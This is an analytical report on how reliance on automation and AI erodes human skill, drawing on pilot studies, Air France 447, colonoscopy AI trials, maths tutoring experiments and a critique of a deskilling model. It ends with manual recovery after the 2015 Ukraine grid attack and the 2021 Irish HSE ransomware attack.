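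## Airline pilots and the practice of flying by hand

Airlines delegated most routine flying to machines decades ago, and they have probably worked longer than any other industry at keeping people able to take it back. The engineers who relearned how to make Fogbank had years to do it, but pilots may have less than a minute to take over when an autopilot switches itself off at 35,000 feet.

### Why automation makes taking over harder

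In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make its human operators more important while leaving them less able to do their job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but also used examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

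After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over is harder, because it requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few small movements, and it settles smoothly at the new level. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target, and an experienced operator who has only watched for years may do the same.

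That person also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but nobody has time for that in an emergency. People also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulators if that wasn't possible. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

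The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Three decades later, a team led by a NASA psychologist tested much of that argument on airline pilots.

### What sixteen pilots could still do

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They sometimes flew by hand while following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer. At other times they flew by hand using the instruments alone, which only two of the sixteen said they ever practised.

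The pilots had kept most of their hand-flying skill. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 percent of cases with the autopilot on, 23 percent when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15 percent when flying by hand with the instruments alone. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. During this maneuver, which happens fast, they missed 38 percent of the assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

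The pilots did worse at the mental work. They had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route for them. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position this way was "flat-out intellectual work". Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole task without a significant error.

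The researchers also turned off the alerts for instrument failures and made some instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged, all sixteen pilots said something was wrong, but only eleven checked the other altimeters, and twelve drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong, fifteen followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but half of the group went on to set off the warning between 4 and 13 times.

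The test was harsher than an ordinary flight because the pilots lost the alerts and each had a co-pilot who had been told not to point out problems. The sample was also small. If six of sixteen pilots fail a task, the true failure rate among such pilots could be anywhere from about 15 to 65 percent. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much ability they had lost. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) nevertheless treats a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss in its model of deskilling.

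Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills by following along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they let their minds drift. But inattentive people may also simply fly worse, regardless of what they have forgotten.

A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer had already found this difference between hand and mental skills. They trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had retained their hand control well but had forgotten procedures. A larger study, published by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann in 2016, is less reassuring about hand control. In it, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand from the bare instruments. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew less accurately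 than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight almost second by second in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using data from the recorders, which a search team found on the seabed two years after the crash.

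The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, less than half as many as the other co-pilot. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

At this point the pilots only had to keep the wings level with moderate stick movements, since even in the new mode the aircraft would more or less have held its altitude by itself. Instead, the pilot flying moved the stick almost as far as it would go from side to side, which kept the aircraft rolling, and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. He looks like the operator Bainbridge described, who has become a novice again, though shock and turbulence could have had the same effect.

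The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and several times asked the co-pilot at the controls to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously, and he applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. By then, the airspeed on the other co-pilot's display had been correct for 15 seconds.

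The captain returned 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning was now misleading, because the computers rejected the data behind it whenever the measured speed was very low. It stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, and at least twice he responded by pulling up. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

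Both co-pilots had practised for a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but they had known it was coming, and neither called for the procedure when it happened in flight. They had also expected the warning in their stall training, which took place at around 10,000 feet, where an aircraft has a much wider margin before it stalls than at cruising altitude. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude and could hardly have learned it at work, since airliners normally cruise on autopilot. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings.

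The BEA also blamed the design of the cockpit. No message showed that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the flight director's bars kept disappearing and coming back, possibly with instructions that would have made the stall worse. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and failed to apply the procedure, but they had not strayed far from their flight path. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation had eroded these pilots' skills, and they may never have had the skill they needed that night.

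### What regulators require and what they only advise

After the accident, the BEA called for regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and for training that surprises pilots. Regulators adopted much of this. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule requiring airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings, and gave the airlines until March 2019 to comply. The rule was mainly a response to another crash in 2009, near Buffalo, New York, in which the captain had also pulled up when the stall warning went off. The FAA estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $274 million and $354 million and bring benefits of $689 million. European airlines have had to provide similar training since 2016 and must cover all of it at least every three years.

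This training comes on top of older checks. European airline pilots generally have to pass a check with their employer every six months, usually in a simulator. American captains need one every year, with a second check or a simulator course in between. On both continents, pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. Because of this rule, one of the co-pilots on Flight 447, who had last landed an A330 in early March, flew the outbound leg to Rio himself to keep his qualification.

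Landings mostly exercise the hand skills, which fade most slowly. For the mental skills, Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in flight or in training, and cite evidence that cheaper computer-based simulators can help. The content of the practice also matters. Pilots who said their airline's training covered puzzling instrument readings did no better in the experiment than those who said it didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

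Pilots are mostly encouraged, not required, to fly by hand on ordinary flights. In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to allow it when conditions are suitable, and it published longer guidance in 2022, but neither document sets a minimum amount. An airline can therefore nominally follow the advice even if its pilots switch on the autopilot soon after take-off. In October 2026 Mohan Ranganathan, a former Boeing instructor, was still warning in The New Indian Express' *Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills* that automation was weakening these skills.

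### One pilot at the controls

On long flights, airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay at the controls while the others rest. Some aircraft manufacturers want to allow *extended minimum crew operations*, in which one pilot would fly alone for part of the flight while the other rested. Airlines would save the cost of the extra crew.

Unions oppose flying airliners with one pilot instead of two. *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, a December 2026 statement from the International Transport Workers' Federation, announces that cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff are joining a campaign that pilots' associations started. The unions argue that two pilots check each other's work and share the load in an emergency, and that one can take over if the other falls ill. The unions are also defending jobs, but a 2025 study for the European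 Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly found that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot would be as safe as two.

Fatigue is part of the problem. In a survey of 7,200 European pilots, 76 percent said that in the previous month they had briefly fallen asleep on duty without meaning to, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). A pilots' association with an interest in the result commissioned the survey. Even if the true figure is half that, a second pilot who is awake is valuable.

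Flight 447 gives some support to both sides. Two pilots were at the controls and still lost the aircraft. But the second pilot noticed the climb, and the BEA judged that the corrections he asked for were enough to manage the situation in the short term. The captain took about 50 seconds to reach the cockpit after his colleagues began calling him, and then had to work out what was happening. A lone pilot whose only colleague is asleep would have to wait at least that long for help.

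More automation could reduce this dependence, but regulators would have to decide how much to trust it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation as companies demonstrate cockpit systems.

### Why the system works, and who lacks one

The extreme safety of airline travel doesn't show that pilots are good at taking over, because the machines are reliable enough that pilots rarely have to. The crews who lost their airspeed readings on flights before Flight 447 and kept flying are somewhat better evidence. They coped without following the procedure, which suggests that basic flying skill gave them a margin for error.

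Inspectors can't be the main reason, since they see so little. At the time of the accident, the French authorities inspected Air France about 80 times a year, while the airline operated 350,000 flights. Crews usually knew what the inspectors expected and behaved accordingly. An internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly.

The simulator checks probably do more. They let an examiner see a pilot handle an engine fire without risking anybody's life, and a pilot who fails cannot fly passengers again until they pass. Because the regulator imposes the checks on every airline, no competitor can undercut the others by dropping them. Licensing also ensures that all pilots learn to fly by hand before they reach an airline cockpit.

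Most work that organisations now give to AI has no such system. For example, a benefits officer who can overrule an algorithm may never have to show that they could decide the case without it.

The bank that delegated its payment screening could copy part of the airlines' system quite cheaply. It could hide the model's scores on a small share of each analyst's cases, the equivalent of Bainbridge's short period of manual control. It could also test analysts on old payments whose outcome is known, with a few unfamiliar schemes mixed in, and bar those who fail from the reserve list until they pass. But managers will be tempted to cut this expense if the bank's rivals don't have to do the same.

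New staff are a harder problem. All sixteen pilots in the NASA study had practised flying from the bare instruments early in their training, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for pilots who get less of this practice. An analyst who joins the bank after it adopts the model has no earlier skill to refresh, so the bank would have to teach them to screen payments unaided, which earlier analysts learned on the job.

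## Loss of skill among doctors and students who use AI

Airlines can refresh skills that their pilots once learned, but a hospital that adopts AI may eventually employ doctors who never worked without it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure what doctors and students can do without the AI they are used to. Some studies test whether trained people lose a skill, and others test whether learners acquire it at all.

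### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools mark suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor works.

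Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so their doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before the tool arrived with those from the three months afterwards. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the tool arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

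Before the doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and only four doctors improved. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

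The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards, and cancers in six patients before and eight afterwards. These growths are rare, though, so a study of this size could easily miss a change.

### What else changed in those months

Nobody randomised the doctors to use AI or not, so anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the study's colonoscopies before they had AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier and more tired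 doctors might have missed more growths. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The researchers adjusted for this, but Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou also points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

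The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for doubt. In earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost skill, the AI might have made up for only half of the loss. But the result would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

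A few doctors account for much of the drop. The five women's rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest. The researchers acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors redirect their attention, perhaps spending less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish team described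 its study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

### Doctors tested after the AI was gone

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when doctors return to working without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, because this did not require laboratory confirmation of the type of growth.

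| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (range 0.76 to 1.12), without adjusting for differences between patients. The equivalent figure from the Polish study, 0.70, is outside that range, but the two studies measured different things.

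Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who rely on AI might search less carefully while they use it regularly and recover after they stop. For the experienced Norwegians, the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. They could have performed worse in the first few weeks without this being visible in the overall figure, and those weeks matter most to a hospital that has just lost its AI.

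The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had little skill to lose by using it. The less experienced doctors' last phase came well over a year after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A three-year Japanese study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies also found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. According to an editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and weaker ones stayed the same. The study took place at a single centre, and its authors included developers of the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal from a study whose design was open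 to confounding. Given the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese results, a lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy looks possible but unproven.

### Mathematics students with GPT-4

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the main experiment on students. High-school students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes could use GPT-4 without restrictions, some used a tutoring version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest had no AI. All the students then took exams without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

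Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data from 2,848 student sessions in 44 classrooms. On a scale from 0 to 1, unrestricted GPT-4 raised practice scores by 0.137 and lowered exam scores by 0.054. The tutor raised practice scores by 0.361 and lowered exam scores by only 0.004. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions were helping students learn.

The 17 percent exam loss is uncertain. Students in the same class share a teacher and a classroom, so their results are not independent, and only 13 classes had unrestricted GPT-4. Six of those classes had teachers with no class in another group, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the AI from that of the teacher. Using methods suited to so few classes, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues put the effect between −0.124 and +0.015 (p ≈ 0.11), so the data are compatible with a large loss or with none.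 The tutor was clearly better than unrestricted GPT-4 for practice scores, but the data are not enough to show that it was better for exam scores.

Students took the exam minutes after practising similar problems, so it measured what they had learned in one session, not what they would remember months later. Other experiments suggest that the way people use AI affects what they learn. In one, students who practised writing with AI later wrote better on their own.

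Learners can also pick up an AI's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which trainees practised diagnosis with an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one type. When they later worked alone, they misdiagnosed 26 percent of cases of that type, compared with 1 percent for trainees who had never used the AI. They made slightly fewer errors than the comparison group on other cases. If a hospital withdraws an AI because of a fault like this, the people who take over may make the same mistakes.

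### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

If the effect in the mathematics experiment is real, the students learned less than their classmates. This is not deskilling in the strict sense, because they did not lose an ability they had already mastered. The Polish doctors had been doing colonoscopies for decades, so any effect on them would be a loss of existing skill.

People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, which psychologists call the *savings effect*, but a doctor who never had a skill needs the full training. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) expect the savings effect to hold for skills that people have let AI take over. They add that faster relearning may not help in aviation or medicine, where someone may need the skill immediately.

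Tests of experienced staff can miss a fall in the number of doctors who can work without AI. Suppose a department has 20 doctors who all trained before AI, and each year one retires and a doctor who can work only with AI replaces them. After ten years, tests of the remaining older doctors might show no decline, but only half of the department could work unaided.

In a letter printed alongside the one from van de Sande and colleagues, the doctors Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that colonoscopy trainees may learn to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps. They recommend regular training sessions without AI.

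The early evidence on trainees is more encouraging than the warnings, but there is little of it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. The less experienced Norwegians kept their skill after they stopped using AI, but each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

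*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* points out that a training exercise can still be worthwhile when AI can complete it, because the exercise may have been how people developed judgement. A trainee who searches for polyps unaided may find nothing that the AI would have missed, but still learns what to look for.

### Two equations for skill and delegation

Park and colleagues published a mathematical model in March 2026 that predicts when delegating to AI makes human skill collapse. Its two variables, human skill (H) and the share of tasks that people delegate (D), each range from 0 to 1.

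dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in skill, H, over time. Its first term is learning, and α sets the speed. People learn only from tasks they do themselves, so the term contains (1 − D), where D is the share of work they delegate. The factor (H + ε) makes learning faster for people who already know something, and (1 − H) slows it as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. The second term is forgetting, which grows with both H and D, and β sets its speed.

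The second equation gives the change in delegation. In the first term, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second term is social pressure, with strength δ, which leads people to delegate more when average delegation, D̄, is high. Both terms contain D(1 − D), which keeps delegation between 0 and 1 and slows its change when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

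In a simulation of 100 people whose skill started at about 0.8, skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 with an AI at 0.85 and to 0.162 with an AI at 0.90. The researchers place a critical threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

They also report large benefits from unaided work. With an AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without it left skill at 0.305, which is 92 percent higher than the 0.159 reached without that requirement. When the AI failed in a quarter of the time steps, skill settled at 0.346, compared with 0.127 when the AI never failed.

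They claim that people can hardly recover a skill after losing it. They write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

### How fast skill returns in the model

The first equation gives a much shorter recovery. Suppose people have lost all their skill and then stop delegating completely. With D at zero, the forgetting term disappears and the equation becomes

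dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

Separating the variables and integrating from zero skill to a level h gives the time t needed to reach h:

t = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / (α(1 + ε)).

For half of full skill, h is 0.5. With ε at 0.01, the logarithm is ln(0.51/0.005) = ln 102, or about 4.62. Dividing by 1.01 gives

t ≈ 4.6/α.

Park and colleagues instead suggest a timescale of 1/(αε), or 100/α. With their baseline α of 0.05, they say half recovery takes about 2,000 time units, but their equation gives 92. They get their figure by treating learning as if it stayed at its zero-skill speed, αε. In the equation, learning speeds up as people gain skill, and H + ε at first doubles about every 14 time units.

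Another passage in the same paper supports the shorter time. In a test of different values of ε, the authors report a recovery time of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01. The formula gives 77.7 units for half recovery if people start with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero, so the authors probably calculated half recovery from that starting point.

Recovery is also no slower than loss. At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 154 time units to fall from full skill to 0.01. They then need about 78 units without AI to get back to 0.5 and 136 to reach 0.95.

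Recovery could still take centuries if learning were slow enough. The paper fits the first equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and estimates α at 0.013 and β at 0.004. If the time unit is a year, recovering half of a completely lost skill would take about 350 years. But at those rates, a decade of full delegation would remove only about 4 percent of skill. Neither set of numbers supports the claim that a decade of delegation takes centuries to undo.

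The model also leaves out the savings effect, which is that people relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it. In the model, they relearn it at the same speed as a beginner learns it, so real recovery among trained people may be even faster.

### Where the lasting dependence comes from

Dependence lasts in the model because people keep delegating. If everyone behaves alike, D̄ equals D, and the second equation becomes

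dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

Delegation rises when the part in square brackets is positive. When people have almost no skill and delegate almost everything, that part is close to γK + δ. Both terms are positive, so people who try to do a little more themselves soon drift back to the AI. While the AI is available, its greater ability is enough to cause this even without social pressure.

If the AI disappears, K becomes zero and only social pressure, δ, keeps people dependent. Without social pressure, the part in brackets would be −γH, and delegation would start to fall as soon as people had any skill, though slowly at first. With the baseline values (γ = δ = 0.5), delegation falls only once skill exceeds the share of tasks people delegate. People who delegate nearly everything therefore stay dependent, because everyone around them is still delegating.

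That is an odd description of a hospital that has lost its AI, because its doctors have nothing to delegate to. D is then zero, and the much faster recovery from the first equation applies. Social pressure makes more sense when the AI is still available and people are trying to use it less. For example, doctors whose department wants them to practise unaided may go back to the AI because their colleagues elsewhere use it.

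In the model, such a department has to keep its doctors working unaided until they are better than the AI. With an AI at 0.90, doctors starting from nothing would need about 6.7/α, or 135 time units. If they began using the AI again before then, delegation would start to spread. In practice, many AI systems will remain better than the people who use them, so a department would need a permanent rule about unaided work rather than a single period of retraining.

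### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

The threshold at 0.85 appears in simulations with random variation. Park and colleagues attribute this to chance pushing some individuals into dependence early. The two equations have no such threshold, and a population with full skill and no delegation stays that way as long as the AI's ability is below 1.

People's initial skill and delegation probably matter too. In the simulations, people begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is slightly better than they are from the start. In the paper's runs of the equations that began with a skill of 0.95 and almost no delegation, skill stayed near 1 for every AI below 1. The paper's tests of the threshold varied the learning, forgetting and delegation rates, which moved the threshold only between about 0.82 and 0.92. The paper does not report how the threshold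 changes with initial skill.

The paper applies the threshold to real systems by dividing AI scores by human experts' scores on four tests, which covered general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4's ratio averaged 0.86, which would put it just above the threshold. A less favourable estimate of its bar exam result lowers the average to 0.83, just below the threshold. The threshold is a poor basis for policy because a different estimate of one exam result can move a system across it.

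These ratios also don't measure K as the model defines it. K has to be on the same scale as the skill of the people doing the work, but a ratio of exam scores depends on how hard the questions are. On a test with four options per question, someone who guesses gets about 25 percent, which would count as more than a quarter of an expert's ability. A high score on a medical exam is also weak evidence that an AI can find polyps. And because the ratio is capped at 1, an AI that far surpasses experts gets the same K as one that only matches them.

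The forgetting rates have similar problems. The authors calculated each one from a single decline over a known time. For the Polish doctors, detection fell by 21 percent of its starting value in about 12 weeks, so β is −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. A formula with one unknown always fits one number exactly, so the fit is not evidence for the model, and the authors accept that it has "zero degrees of freedom". The students' rate describes how much less they learned than their classmates, not how much they forgot.

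The failure rate of Casner's pilots is the weakest of these measures. The model uses it as the percentage of skill lost, but a failure rate depends on the pass mark. Suppose pilots' scores are spread evenly from 70 to 90, and the pass mark is 70. If every pilot loses 8 points, 40 percent fail, although average skill has fallen by only 10 percent, from 80 to 72.

Park and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, writing that "current evidence supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions", and that the threshold is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. Given how they obtained the decay rates, the evidence for those is also weaker than they suggest.

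### How much unaided practice is enough

In the simulation, people required to do 20 percent of their tasks unaided end up with nearly twice as much skill as those with no such rule, but they still fall from 0.8 of full skill to less than a third. They need to do 40 percent of tasks unaided to finish above half, at 0.528. A hospital that adopted the 20 percent rule because of this model should not expect its doctors to be able to take over from AI.

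In the simulation, AI failures help people keep their skills in the same way practice sessions do, because everyone does all their own work for one step. Rare failures helped very little, and skill was 0.16 when the AI failed 5 percent of the time. An AI that fails a quarter of the time would be useless for most medical work. Scheduled practice gives people the same experience without leaving patients to depend on an AI that fails.

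The Polish study does not support the 20 percent rule or any other specific amount of practice. Park and colleagues treat its doctors as continuously exposed to AI, but the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies (47 percent) without it. If they lost skill, doing almost half of their procedures unaided did not prevent the loss. If something else caused the drop, it cannot be used to estimate the model's forgetting rate.

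Doctors may also learn little from a day without AI if they never find out what they missed. They could find out from a second examination, or by practicing on recorded cases with known answers.

Trials could measure how much unaided work doctors need to keep their skills by randomly assigning them different shares of it and testing them at intervals. Until then, hospitals can schedule practice without AI and track performance with and without it separately, as van de Sande and colleagues advise. If hospitals also record who trained before the AI arrived, they can see whether experienced doctors are losing skills or new ones never learned them.

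## Running a power grid and hospitals by hand after cyberattacks

Studies of pilots and doctors test one person at a time, but two cyberattacks, on power companies in Ukraine and on Ireland's health service, showed how whole organisations cope when they suddenly lose their automation. Neither case involved AI, but staff had to keep an essential service going without their usual systems, as they would have to after a sudden loss of AI.

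### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, control-room staff at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies watched cursors move across their screens by themselves. Attackers had logged in remotely with stolen passwords and were opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The staff's keyboards and mice no longer worked. The attackers hit more than 50 substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in an update to the public version of the alert, published by CISA.

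The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, changed passwords and scheduled power cuts for the companies' own data centres. At one company they disabled the internal telephone system that linked head office to the substations. They also corrupted the converters that carry commands to substation equipment, and even the manufacturer could not repair them. The companies could not operate the affected substations remotely until they replaced these devices.

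After the cyberattack on the Ukrainian power grid, crews travelled to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within one to six hours, according to lecture notes on industrial security from LMU (2026). SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that one company had 30 substations disconnected for three hours.

Restoring the automation took much longer. In March 2016, more than ten weeks after the attack, ICS-CERT found all three companies still working under constraints. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the worst-hit companies spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks. They presumably had to send someone to a substation for switching that a dispatcher used to do from a desk.

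Older equipment helped because the companies had added remote control to breakers that people could still operate by hand. The attackers took over the remote controls and then destroyed part of them, but the breakers still worked. If the breakers could have been operated only over the network, the crews would have had to wait for new converters. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, think the companies' automation helped make them attractive targets because an outsider could use it to open many breakers at once.

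The crews also had experience of manual operation, which ICS-CERT credits with the quick recovery even though none of the companies had a plan for a hostile takeover of their control systems. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from interviews with the companies, and the investigators could not independently review the technical evidence. ICS-CERT warned that American utilities generally rely more on automation and would need a comprehensive plan.

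The Ukrainians were also lucky that temperatures in much of the country rose above 10°C that day, in a month that is normally bitterly cold. Local hospitals kept backup generators because power cuts were common. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low, so the attack doesn't show how the crews would have coped with ten times as many substations.

### Ireland, May 2021

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) provides the country's public health care, including 54 acute hospitals. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals activated *ransomware*, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the attackers can demand payment for the key. To contain the damage, the HSE switched off all its computer systems, including those the ransomware had not reached. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, scans, email and networked phones.

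PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, reports that emergency care continued but 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning, including outpatient clinics, scans and planned operations. The following week, the HSE expected to see only 40 percent of its usual 14,000 outpatients a day and was admitting half its usual number of inpatients, according to The Irish Times' *HSE cyberattack*.

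Staff went back to pen and paper. To order a blood test, a doctor filled in a form and someone carried it to the laboratory, where staff entered the details by hand. The results came back much the same way. One hospital had no appointment data, so its staff did not know how to process patients who arrived without their appointment letter. A surgeon telephoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, not knowing that the patient had already had the operation.

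The HSE had planned for storms, pandemics and terrorist attacks, which bring in more patients, but had assumed that its buildings, staff and computers would still be available. Its continuity plans did not cover a total loss of IT lasting weeks. The four maternity hospitals that shared an electronic record system had planned only for short outages. The HSE also had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, which slowed the early response.

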